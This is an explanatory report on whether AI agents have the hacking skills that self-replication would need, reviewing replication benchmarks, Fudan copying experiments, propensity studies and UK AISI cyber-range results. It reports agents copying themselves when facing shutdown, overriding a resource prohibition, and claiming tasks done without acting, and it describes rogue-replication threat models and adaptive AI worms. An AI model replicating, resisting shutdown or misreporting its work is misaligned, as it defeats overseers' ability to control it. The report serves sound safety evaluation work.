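# Do current AI systems have the hacking skills that self-replication would require?

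## What a self-replicating AI agent would need

A self-replicating AI agent is an AI system that sets up working copies of itself on other computers without human help. AI safety researchers have long worried about such agents, mainly because a program running on many machines can't be switched off from a single place. In 2026 two research groups reported agents that broke into purpose-built test machines, installed a language model there and set the new copy to work on the next target. Whether an agent could do the same to defended computers depends largely on its offensive cyber skills, meaning its ability to find a way into a machine, take control of it and stay there.

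An agent replicates autonomously when it copies itself to another machine on its own. The replication is recursive if the copies then make further copies. A single successful copy only takes an agent from one machine to two, while recursion lets the number of copies keep growing. Recursion is also harder, because each copy has to repeat everything its parent did from a machine that the parent set up.

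### The parts of a copy

An AI agent consists of a model and the software around it. The model's weights are a file of learned numbers, and any machine that runs a copy must hold them. The agent harness is the software that lets the model run commands and work through a task over many steps. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) also counts the prompt that gives the agent its task. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds the runtime environment, which is the supporting programs needed to run the model. The harness and prompt are small, but the weights of the largest model that Air and colleagues copied came to about 119 gigabytes, and the receiving machine needed graphics processors (GPUs) with enough memory to run it.

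An agent can copy its own model only if it can get the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an agent built on one can copy the file from its own machine or download it again from a public site. Some agents in Air and colleagues' experiments downloaded it again, although no one had suggested it. The weights of a closed model stay on its developer's servers, and an agent that reaches the model over the internet can't copy them. When Air and colleagues tested closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, they therefore provided the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model, for the agents to install. Those runs test skills that self-replication requires, but they are not self-replication in the strict sense because the agents were not copying their own models. A closed model's harness could spread without the weights and keep calling the developer's servers, but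 the developer could then cut off its access.

### Worms, and AI that improves itself

Self-copying software is much older than language models. A computer worm is malicious software that spreads between machines by copying itself. In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains that a conventional worm can use only the flaws its makers chose in advance, so patching those flaws stops it. An AI-driven worm could work out an attack for each machine and try another if the first failed.

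An ordinary worm can be a small program with modest hardware needs, but an AI agent's adaptability depends on a capable language model, which needs hardware that most machines lack. Guan and colleagues eased this problem by letting weak devices run only the harness and send their queries to a captured machine with a GPU. They count those devices as machines their worm spread to. By a stricter definition, only a machine that holds and runs the model's weights has a full copy, and this difference matters when comparing their results with those of other groups.

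Replication is also distinct from recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Copying leaves the weights unchanged, while building a better model takes research ability and a great deal of computing power but doesn't necessarily require hacking. Replication can still lead to improvement if the copies vary. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies better at avoiding detection or making money would crowd out the rest.

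### From "replication and adaptation" to "rogue replication"

The current discussion goes back to *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023), a paper from ARC Evals, the nonprofit now called METR. It introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has this capability to the extent that it can make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install its own weights and harness on new systems while improving itself, and switch strategies when one fails. The definition leaves out stealing the weights because Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk if somebody had already leaked them.

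The researchers built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and tested them on twelve tasks they considered easier than replicating in the wild. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. None of the twelve required breaking into a computer through a software flaw. The closest to an attack was a phishing email aimed at a student who had agreed to take part. The money in the definition could come from freelance work as well as from crime, so hacking was one of several possible means. Anthropic's version of the test gave hacking more weight. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic listed exploiting software vulnerabilities and surviving without human intervention among the things to measure.

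In November 2024, METR published its rogue replication threat model, which treats AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. This moved the emphasis from making copies to keeping the computing resources they run on. A year later, when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it described rogue replication as agents' ability to acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and to prevent their own shutdown. METR thought OpenAI's models were very unlikely to reach this point within six months if progress stayed on trend. It estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours 40 minutes, and its aggressive projection for April 2026 was tasks of 13 hours 25 minutes.

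The period that forecast covered has ended, and the numbers behind it are old. Anthropic reports that METR has since measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from another developer. METR also argued, independently of those numbers, that a rogue agent would have to avoid detection by police and fraud-prevention teams while running complex operations, and that agents had generally done worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. It cited agents that solved hard hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

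### The prerequisites

An agent that spreads by hacking must first find a machine with a weakness it can exploit. The machine also needs suitable hardware if it is to run a full copy of the agent. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is likely to be finding servers that are reachable, exploitable and equipped with GPUs. The agent then has to get in by exploiting a software flaw, using a stolen password or deceiving an employee. Its initial access is often limited, so taking control of the machine usually requires getting administrator rights as well. If the agent needs a different machine, it has to reach it from the one it has entered. An agent that runs on a closed model would also have to obtain the model's weights, which the developer guards.

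The last offensive skill is persistence, which means keeping access over time, including after attempts to remove the intruder. Recursive replication depends heavily on it, because a copy that lasts longer can make more attempts to spread. Suppose each attempt on a new machine succeeds with probability *p*, and a copy makes *n* attempts on average before somebody removes it. The number of copies tends to grow only if *n* × *p* is greater than 1, so an agent that succeeds 6 percent of the time would need about 17 attempts per copy. It may get that many if nobody is watching, but even an agent with a far better success rate could die out if defenders respond within an hour.

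The remaining requirements are closer to system administration than to hacking. The agent has to move a very large file without the transfer failing. It then has to install the software that runs the model, fit the model into the available memory, and check that the copy responds to prompts. It also needs computing power, or money to pay for it, for as long as the copies run.

### Renting computers

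An agent that rents its machines does not need many of the offensive skills on the list, because a cloud provider's customers can choose suitable hardware from a menu and get control of it when they pay.

| Requirement | Spreading by break-in | Spreading by renting |
|---|---|---|
| Find a weak machine and get in | Needed for each new machine | Not needed |
| Gain control | Usually takes a further attack | Comes with the rental |
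| Reach further machines | Often needed | Rent another |
| Obtain guarded weights | Closed models only | Closed models only |
| Keep access | Against the machine's owner | Against the provider, fraud teams and police |
| Move and run the weights | On whatever hardware the victim has | On hardware the agent chooses |
| Money or compute | Stolen compute | Steady income and an account that passes checks |

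For an agent that rents computers rather than hacking into them, the main difficulties are money and identity. A single GPU able to run the smaller models that Air and colleagues tested costs $1 to $2 an hour by their figures, or roughly $700 to $1,450 a month for one copy running continuously. Each new copy adds the same amount, while a worm on stolen machines costs its operator nothing extra per infection.

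The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a 2025 benchmark, provides evidence on whether agents could manage the rental. It splits replication into obtaining weights, obtaining resources, installing copies and persisting. The models it tested were good at navigating providers' websites, choosing machines of the right size and handling cryptocurrency. They had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money, but failed completely at a simulated identity check that asked for a selfie and a matching forged document. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed identity checks as a step that models could not reliably pass. That barrier may not have lasted, since the institute expected newer image generators to raise the score substantially. A human accomplice with an account would also remove it.

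Whether an agent needs hacking skills therefore depends on how it would replicate. An agent that cannot hack might still replicate if it has money, a willing helper and weights that anyone can download. Evidence of weak hacking rules out only the routes that require breaking into other people's machines. Hacking skill is also not enough on its own, because the agent would need patience and administrative competence to keep a population of copies running.

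### Capability and propensity

Most tests of replication aim to measure whether a system can replicate if it tries (capability), not whether it tends to try (propensity). When an agent refused a task, Kinniment and colleagues replaced the refusal with a sentence of compliance and let the model continue, so that they could measure its capability. Air and colleagues left refusals out of their success rates for the same reason.

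In practice, a model's ability is hard to separate from its willingness. The AI Security Institute saw models report tasks as finished without having taken any action, or skip parts that seemed ethically dubious. Such avoidance looks like inability in the scores, so a low score can understate what a model could do.

For the question of skills, a model's capability matters more than its propensity to replicate, because a person can supply the intention. Someone who deliberately releases an AI worm needs a model that can spread and will follow instructions, and users can train the refusals out of an open-weight model. Propensity matters much more when an agent sets out to replicate on its own initiative.

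### Four settings for the evidence

Researchers may describe self-replication as "within reach" on the strength of very different tests. The weakest evidence comes from tests of a single skill in isolation. These include most of RepliBench's tasks and capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained security puzzles where finding a hidden string proves success. Somebody else has completed the earlier steps, and the model starts from a clean position. Failure on such tests is more informative than success. The AI Security Institute argues that a model which cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but it does not claim that a model which can do them all can replicate. An agent that completes each of eight steps 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, finishes the whole chain only 43 percent of the time. Real agents can retry a failed step, but they can also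 carry an early mistake forward. Zhou and Freeman (2026) report in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models can already do many of the single steps but make mistakes when combining them.

A simplified chain tests whether an agent can join the steps together. The agent must complete every step in one run, but researchers have planted flaws in the target machines so that a way in exists. In the tests by Air and colleagues, each target had one easy vulnerability and no defensive layers, and the prompt told the agent which machine to attack. Many cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must link a series of steps to reach a goal, are similar but larger. In this kind of test, "within reach" means that the agent can complete the whole process when a vulnerability is known to exist.

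The agent has no such assurance against a realistic target. The software may be fully patched, the machine may not contain a useful password, and security tools or staff may notice the attempt and respond. Success shows that the agent can compromise a system that wasn't built to test it, but it may involve only a single break-in, without the agent moving any weights or leaving a copy running.

The most demanding setting is long-term operation in the real world. For weeks or months, an agent would have to find its own targets or customers, keep its copies supplied with hardware, and replace those it lost to owners, providers and police. *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar point about loss of control in general, which would require a system to combine many capabilities in sequence, over long periods and outside the laboratory. No one can test this fully without releasing a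 self-replicating agent, which is what the test is meant to guard against, so judgments about this setting have to rest on inference from the other three settings and on any known incidents.

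## Separate skills tested by RepliBench and the Fudan experiments

RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute released in April 2025, tests the separate skills that replication would take. In December 2024 and March 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai instead told agents to copy themselves and checked whether a working copy appeared. The results seem to disagree, because Fudan's best agents usually succeeded, while the institute found that more advanced models could not yet do everything replication requires. Most of the disagreement comes from what the Fudan researchers gave their agents at the start.

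### RepliBench's tasks and scores

To build RepliBench, the AI Security Institute listed what an agent would have to do to replicate across the internet, then divided each ability into smaller ones until it reached skills it could test. It adapted this method from fault trees, which engineers use to trace a failure to its possible causes. The institute's announcement describes four domains, 20 families of related tasks and 86 individual tasks, although another passage gives the number of tasks as 65. The agents worked in an isolated environment, with simulated versions of outside services such as cloud providers where possible.

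| Domain | Example of a task | Results in spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Move a model's weights to another server past security measures of varying strength | Struggled against the more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud account, including simulated email and text-message checks | Mostly good, but no model could reliably pass the identity check |
| Replicating onto compute | Set up copies across a network of machines, each able to do the same task | Struggled |
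| Persistence | Build a system for controlling many machines to a fixed specification | Struggled |

Moving weights past defences comes closest to hacking. None of the examples in the institute's announcement involves breaking into a stranger's computer.

The main score, pass@10, is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in ten attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, did best of the seven models. It scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when counting only the hardest variants. Pass@10 is a lenient standard, because a model that completes a task 6.7 percent of the time has an even chance of at least one success in ten attempts, if the attempts are independent. That success rate may be enough for an agent that can retry without consequence, but an agent whose first failure sets off an alarm needs a high success rate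 on a single attempt.

The models failed the identity check partly because they often drew overly simple ID cards instead of realistic photographs. They also had trouble setting up an agent from scratch that would keep running. This is a more serious obstacle for an agent that breaks into machines, because it never needs to show identification. Some failures had little to do with skill. Agents ended runs early or handed in incomplete work despite instructions not to, and some refused to continue once they noticed that the environment was simulated.

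The AI Security Institute updated the results in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which tracks success on 11 of the 20 families, chosen from all four domains. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models passed 60 percent by summer 2025. In the third quarter of 2025, the five top-scoring models were still better at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, than at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. The institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete several such steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

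The institute does not appear to have published any RepliBench scores in 2026, so the latest public results are more than a year old and cover models several generations behind the current ones. These results are good evidence of rapid improvement, but they are too old to show that the late stages are still difficult.

### Copying on request at Fudan

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, tested agents built on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They told each agent to replicate itself as a running instance on the local device, then left it alone. A trial succeeded if it ended with a second agent that had the same functions and ran separately from the first. The Llama agent succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and the Qwen agent in 9 of 10. Neither agent refused in any trial.

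The agents began with a folder that held their own weights and code. In most successful runs, they explored this folder, worked out that they consisted of a model server and a program that controlled it, and started a second copy of both. A run could take more than 30 steps. Before each action, the harness made the agent describe its situation, identify what was missing and plan three steps ahead. The researchers thought this might help with long tasks.

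Some failures were basic. In three trials the Llama agent lacked the knowledge to replicate itself. In some runs it started a dummy server and treated it as the copy's model. One agent ended its own run by shutting down its model server in response to a suspected conflict between two programs over the same network port.

These success rates are for copies made within a single computer. In their first experiments, Pan and colleagues connected two machines over a local network, and an agent copied itself from one to the other. For safety, they then ran the repeated trials on one isolated machine. They also asked agents to pass the replication instruction on to their copies, and some succeeded, but they gave no success rate for these chains. The main rates are also rough, because five successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate from about 19 to 81 percent.

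The group extended the work to 32 models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. This time the copy had to run in a separate container, which works like a lightweight virtual machine, on the same physical server. The agent logged in to a simulated cloud service to get the container, then moved its weights and code into it, installed the required software and started the copy. The researchers deliberately left some software off the list of requirements, so the agent had to discover what was missing. They stopped larger models after two hours and smaller ones after 40 minutes, and counted a trial as successful if the copy responded to a greeting.

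Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best two, built on Mistral Large and Qwen2.5 32B, succeeded in seven. A system built on Qwen2.5 14B, which is small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three. Models with higher scores on LiveBench, a test of general ability, tended to do better (a correlation of 0.69), and no model with a score below 39 succeeded.

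The count of eleven is about as lenient as pass@10, since a system needed only one success to be counted. It may also miss some capable systems, because a system with a true success rate of 25 percent would have about a 6 percent chance of failing all ten trials.

### What the agents already had

The main objection to the Fudan results is that the agents never had to break into the place they copied themselves to. In the repeated trials of the first study, they copied themselves onto the computer they were already running on. In the second, they copied themselves to a container, and the task description included the credentials for the service that allocated it. The researchers' definition of self-replication covers copying to a device that the system can already access. The agents also started with scripts for launching their models, and the researchers made sure the target had a suitable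 GPU.

The Fudan studies are therefore weak evidence about offensive cyber skills. The later experiments by Air and colleagues added the break-in.

The results still show that fairly modest open-weight models could move weights, install missing software and start a copy by early 2025. An agent that gained control of a suitable machine in another way, such as by using a stolen password or renting it, would face many of the same tasks. Relying on those tasks to stop a current model would be unwise.

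RepliBench and the Fudan experiments tested different tasks, which may explain why more advanced models struggled to install copies in RepliBench. A Fudan agent copied a finished package, and its trial ended as soon as the copy responded. RepliBench included harder work, such as setting up a lasting deployment from scratch and getting the copies to replicate themselves.

The Fudan group also argues that its results were more positive than earlier ones from OpenAI and Google DeepMind because those companies' tests failed to draw out everything their models could do. This is plausible, since the harness can make a large difference, but the companies had published too little about their harnesses for the Fudan researchers to check.

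Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, treated the disagreement between RepliBench and the second Fudan study as a real conflict. They rated how well each study measured replication, how much of replication it covered and how far its results would carry over to real conditions. The two studies got identical ratings on all three, but RepliBench pointed against autonomous replication and the Fudan study pointed towards it. Under the review's rules, this made the overall evidence "speculative".

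The same review's observation that one study tests breadth and the other depth is more useful than that label. An agent can be good at copying a prepared package and bad at building a lasting deployment, so both results can be true. Uuk and colleagues searched for studies only up to August 2025, so their verdict leaves out the 2026 experiments with break-ins.

### Smaller tasks and copying under pressure

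Two further studies appeared in September 2025. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on five short command-line tasks. The agents had to copy their own code, start a new process, leave a hidden process running, schedule a program to restart, and copy their code into a neighbouring container. They succeeded in 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task.

The SOCK tasks involve copying code but not the weights of a large model, and the containers had only about 2 gigabytes of memory. Passing therefore shows that an agent can handle ordinary system administration, a much smaller achievement than success in the Fudan experiments. The researchers also defined harder levels, from spreading to remote machines to persisting in a computer's hardware, but the five tasks do not test them.

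SOCK's overall scores don't reliably show which models can replicate. Models score higher for being fast, using few resources and triggering few detectable events, as well as for succeeding, and they get partial credit for failed tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks but came last, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and tied for first. The number of tasks passed is more informative, but each model tried each task only once, so that number could easily change on a second try.

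Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, measured propensity instead. They put agents based on 21 models in charge of a service on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines whose software can run many copies of a program, and did not tell the agents to replicate. In one scenario, the service was overloaded and the agent had to restore normal service. Making extra copies was an obvious remedy, so the researchers measured how often an agent made more than it needed. Claude Sonnet 4 never did in ten trials, while Qwen2.5 72B did every time and made 66 copies in total.

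In the other scenario, an automated process kept removing copies of the service, and the agent had to keep it available. This time Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in nine of ten trials, while Qwen2.5 72B did so in none. A model's restraint in one situation was a poor predictor of its behaviour in another.

The researchers also repeated the overload scenario but forbade agents to use the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies, but Claude Sonnet 4 still made them in every trial. OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in two of ten trials under this rule, and in three of ten when it also faced shutdown for failing. A difference of one trial is too small to support Zhang and colleagues' claim that pressure to survive can override a restriction.

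The scenario in which the service was shrinking is also weak evidence of a survival motive, because the agent was told to keep the service running and making copies was a way to do that. Some agents made far more copies than they needed, which would be a problem for whoever paid for the cluster, but an overcautious administrator might make the same mistake.

The study adds little evidence of skill. The agents already had control of the cluster, and its software handled most of the steps in starting a copy. The closed models ran on their developers' servers throughout, so their copies contained no weights.

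Researchers disagree about whether any model has tried to replicate unprompted. The AI Security Institute wrote in its trends report that there was no evidence yet of models trying this spontaneously. Earlier that year, the Fudan group had reported cases in which an agent working on another task learned that humans intended to shut it down and copied itself without being explicitly told to. The researchers had constructed that situation to see whether the agent would copy itself, so whether these cases count depends partly on how much prompting a "spontaneous" act may involve.

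### From component scores to a complete run

Suppose an agent has to complete one task from each of RepliBench's four domains, and its pass@10 on each, the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, is 50 percent. If it gets ten attempts at each task, its chance of completing all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent. If it gets only one attempt at each, its chance of success per task falls to 6.7 percent and its chance of completing all four to about 1 in 50,000. An agent with these scores could therefore replicate sometimes or almost never, depending on how many attempts it gets at each task.

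The calculation assumes that the stages are independent, which is unlikely. A model that is good at installing software is probably good at managing servers too, so its real chance of completing all the stages could be higher than the product. It could also be lower if mistakes at one stage cause trouble at the next.

The Fudan trials show how much retries can help. An agent that needed 30 actions, each with a 90 percent chance of working, would complete them all without an error only 4 percent of the time. Yet the Qwen2.5 72B agent in the first study succeeded in nine of ten trials. It could read an error message, change its plan and try again, and nobody was watching for failed attempts. An agent trying to enter a defended network might have fewer chances to retry, since defenders could notice its failures.

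The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* states that a perfect RepliBench score "does not necessarily mean that an AI model could successfully self-replicate", or that the model would try to do so spontaneously. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda, likewise treats replication studies as evidence about component capabilities, not as proof that current systems could escape human control.

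Low scores also need careful interpretation. For example, an agent that fails the identity check could still get a suitable machine if it can break into one. RepliBench's published examples and the Fudan trials barely test that ability.

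## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated company networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests break-ins separately from RepliBench, using capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges. In December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of its hardest range, a simulated company network called Zero Energy with no deliberately planted way in, in every run they completed. The result is strong evidence that an AI agent can carry out a long attack by itself. However, no security team was responding, and a setup error gave the models more access than the institute had intended.

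### From puzzles to networks

A capture-the-flag task tests a model on one problem at a time, in a system known to have a weakness. AISI sorts its tasks into four difficulty levels, the hardest being expert. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73 percent of the time.

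Besides solving such puzzles, an intruder in a company's network must work out which machines exist, decide which to attack, and use what it learns on one machine to get into the next. Real attacks can involve dozens of steps across several parts of a network, and AISI built its cyber ranges to test whether models can link those steps.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber skills, addresses this problem in its benchmark *CyScenarioBench*. It found that models often did well on individual tasks but failed when they had to put them in order or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that tests of separate tasks underestimate the risk of real operations, but if these tests hide such failures, they would seem to overstate what a model can do.

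Each range is a single network, so a high success rate on one could partly reflect a good match between the model's strengths and that network's particular flaws. By contrast, the capture-the-flag suite analysed in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) contains 71 tasks, so it samples many kinds of weakness.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

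The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. AISI gave these earlier ranges a weak route for models to find and no active defenders, and it did not penalize models for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

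| Range | Model | Reported in 2026 | Attempts that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
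| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. Across its ten attempts in April, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Three of Mythos Preview's attempts completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Most of its lead over Opus 4.6 therefore came from the three complete attempts.

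Small gains in reliability can make a large difference on a range this long. If the 32 steps were independent and the model had one chance at each, it would need a success rate of about 96 percent per step to finish the range in 3 of 10 attempts, and about 98 percent to finish it in 6 of 10. This calculation ignores retries, but it helps explain how, within a few months, models could go from never finishing a range to finishing it often.

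In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. The improvement could be luck, since two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower three times, which is better evidence of progress because no model had solved that range before. The earlier version had got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary office IT, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

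Both versions had the same name, and AISI noted that a model's abilities can jump without a new release. A published score therefore applies only to the version tested, and it may understate what users of the same product can do a month later.

Models' hacking skills have improved faster than the institute estimated. It tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. It is unclear by how much, because they could complete nearly all of the institute's test tasks, leaving too few hard ones to measure the limits of their abilities.

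### Larger token budgets

A model's progress on a range also depends on how much text AISI lets it process. Models read and write text in tokens, fragments about the length of a short word, and evaluators usually limit the number of tokens per attempt. On The Last Ones, AISI set the limit at 100 million. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with a higher one.

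McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, studied this effect across seven benchmarks, including The Last Ones and the capture-the-flag suite. They allowed up to 50 million tokens for each capture-the-flag task. The cyber data covered ten models on the capture-the-flag tasks and five on The Last Ones, with five runs per task. In their main experiments, which were on subjects other than hacking, they replaced older parts of a long run with a summary so that the model could keep working after its memory filled up.

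Larger token budgets substantially raised scores in cybersecurity and several other subjects. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate a new model's ability more than an old one's, which makes progress look slower than it is. A model may also fail only because it ran out of tokens.

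Models in the cyber tests were told whether they had completed the task, which helps a model decide whether to keep going. This is probably a smaller advantage in hacking than in, say, mathematics, because an intruder can usually check for itself whether it controls a machine.

Each copy of a self-replicating agent would need a new token budget for every network it attacked. On a captured machine, generating those tokens would take time rather than money, and a slow copy might lose the machine before it finished. Running more copies would not necessarily make up for being slow. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests outside cybersecurity, splitting a budget among several shorter attempts helped least on tasks where the model works in an environment that keeps changing as it acts. A computer network is such an environment, so twenty short attempts may achieve less than one long one.

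### How AISI hardened Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the internal network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it is meant to test whether models can find and exploit a route through a professionally reviewed network when nobody has planted one. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with help from SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design and, after seeing the results, urged organisations to reassess their resilience.

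*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest account of the defences. The network has three separately administered parts, for corporate, management and research systems. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and each computer runs endpoint protection software, which detects and blocks malicious activity.

Because Zero Energy has no planted route, it is a different kind of test from The Last Ones. The designers of The Last Ones knew that a route existed, so any failure was due to the model's own shortcomings. On Zero Energy, a model might have failed after days of searching because there was no route to find.

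A network can still have weaknesses that nobody put there on purpose, even when its designers follow good practice throughout. According to The Decoder, the security company XBOW, which tested Mythos Preview in a separate study, pointed out that many vulnerabilities arise only from how a system is configured or from interactions between components that are secure on their own.

The models' goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research part of the network. They started on a machine that was connected to the network but had no login credentials for it. AISI gave them no guidance beyond this goal.

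### The Zero Energy results

GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed every time. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI thought the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

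In the fastest run described in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes, at an estimated cost of $50. The model's median was 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Some press coverage compared the five hours with the five months people had spent building Zero Energy, but that doesn't show how long human attackers would have needed.

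The models' methods surprised AISI as much as their success rate. They formed and tested hypotheses about the protected services, combined what they learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools, using knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen models do this kind of research in its earlier ranges. An AI-driven worm would rely on the same ability to adapt its attacks.

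Twelve successes in twelve runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74 percent, which is still high. All 23 successful runs were against the same network. They show that the models could break into it reliably, but it is much less certain how often the models would succeed against a different company with different software.

The institute says the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can meet this threshold by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy fits that description fairly well. A model can also qualify by developing working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems, but Zero Energy doesn't establish that ability.

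### Inside access and absent defenders

A misconfiguration let the models reach protected internal services without first compromising the outward-facing machines, which is the most important limitation for anyone interested in break-ins. The models still had no credentials, but AISI calls their position "assumed compromise", the security industry's term for a test that begins after an attacker has gained a foothold. The runs therefore tested what a model can do inside a network much better than whether it can get in. AISI plans to test these abilities separately in the next version of the range by starting some runs outside the network and others from a foothold.

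Starting with a foothold is partly realistic, since an agent could make use of someone else's break-in. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, describes a test in which one model saved time and money by building on the progress another model had made on the same target.

Zero Energy's endpoint protection worked automatically, but no person or AI system was monitoring the network for intruders and responding to them. A model could make an easily detectable mistake and carry on. The test therefore didn't measure whether the models could have avoided detection by a security team, or kept their access once somebody tried to remove them. For this reason, RAND has called for cyber evaluations to include active defenders.

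Another test suggests that avoiding detection remains a weak point. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100 percent both on simulated network attack tasks and on tasks that involved finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94 and 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, it scored 52 percent, compared with 51 percent for the older model.

Irregular also found that the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning, so this may not contradict GPT-6 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that helps protect stored credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation. The machines also had no security updates from September 2026 onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Together with the inside access, these missing protections could explain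 much of the difference in results.

Other features of the range could have made it easier or harder to attack than a real network. It was small, had no real users and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services. A larger network gives an intruder more ways in but also more to search through. Zero Energy also lacked the neglected old systems that many companies keep running, which would have given an attacker more opportunities.

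AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards that would normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. Its results therefore don't show what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it had tightened the safeguards before release. Disabling them was the right choice for testing whether the skills exist. A stolen copy running on somebody else's machine would also not be subject to filters that run on the developer's servers, although it would keep any refusals that the developer had trained into the model.

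The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". It gave the models no human help, and a better harness or a larger budget might have improved their performance. The description is reasonable for this network, but the models might do worse on others. They had inside access and faced no security team, which made the network easier to attack than a well-run real one.

### The steps between a break-in and a copy

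The ranges provide the best evidence on whether an agent that spreads by hacking could take control of machines and move from one to the next. The Last Ones and Zero Energy both required these skills over long runs, and the leading models of late 2026 have them, at least on a network that nobody is monitoring.

The evidence on entering a network from outside is weaker. AISI's conclusion from The Last Ones covered only attacks in which somebody had already gained access to the network, and the setup error in Zero Energy removed much of the work of gaining access. The institute also gave the models a network to attack, so they did not have to find a victim.

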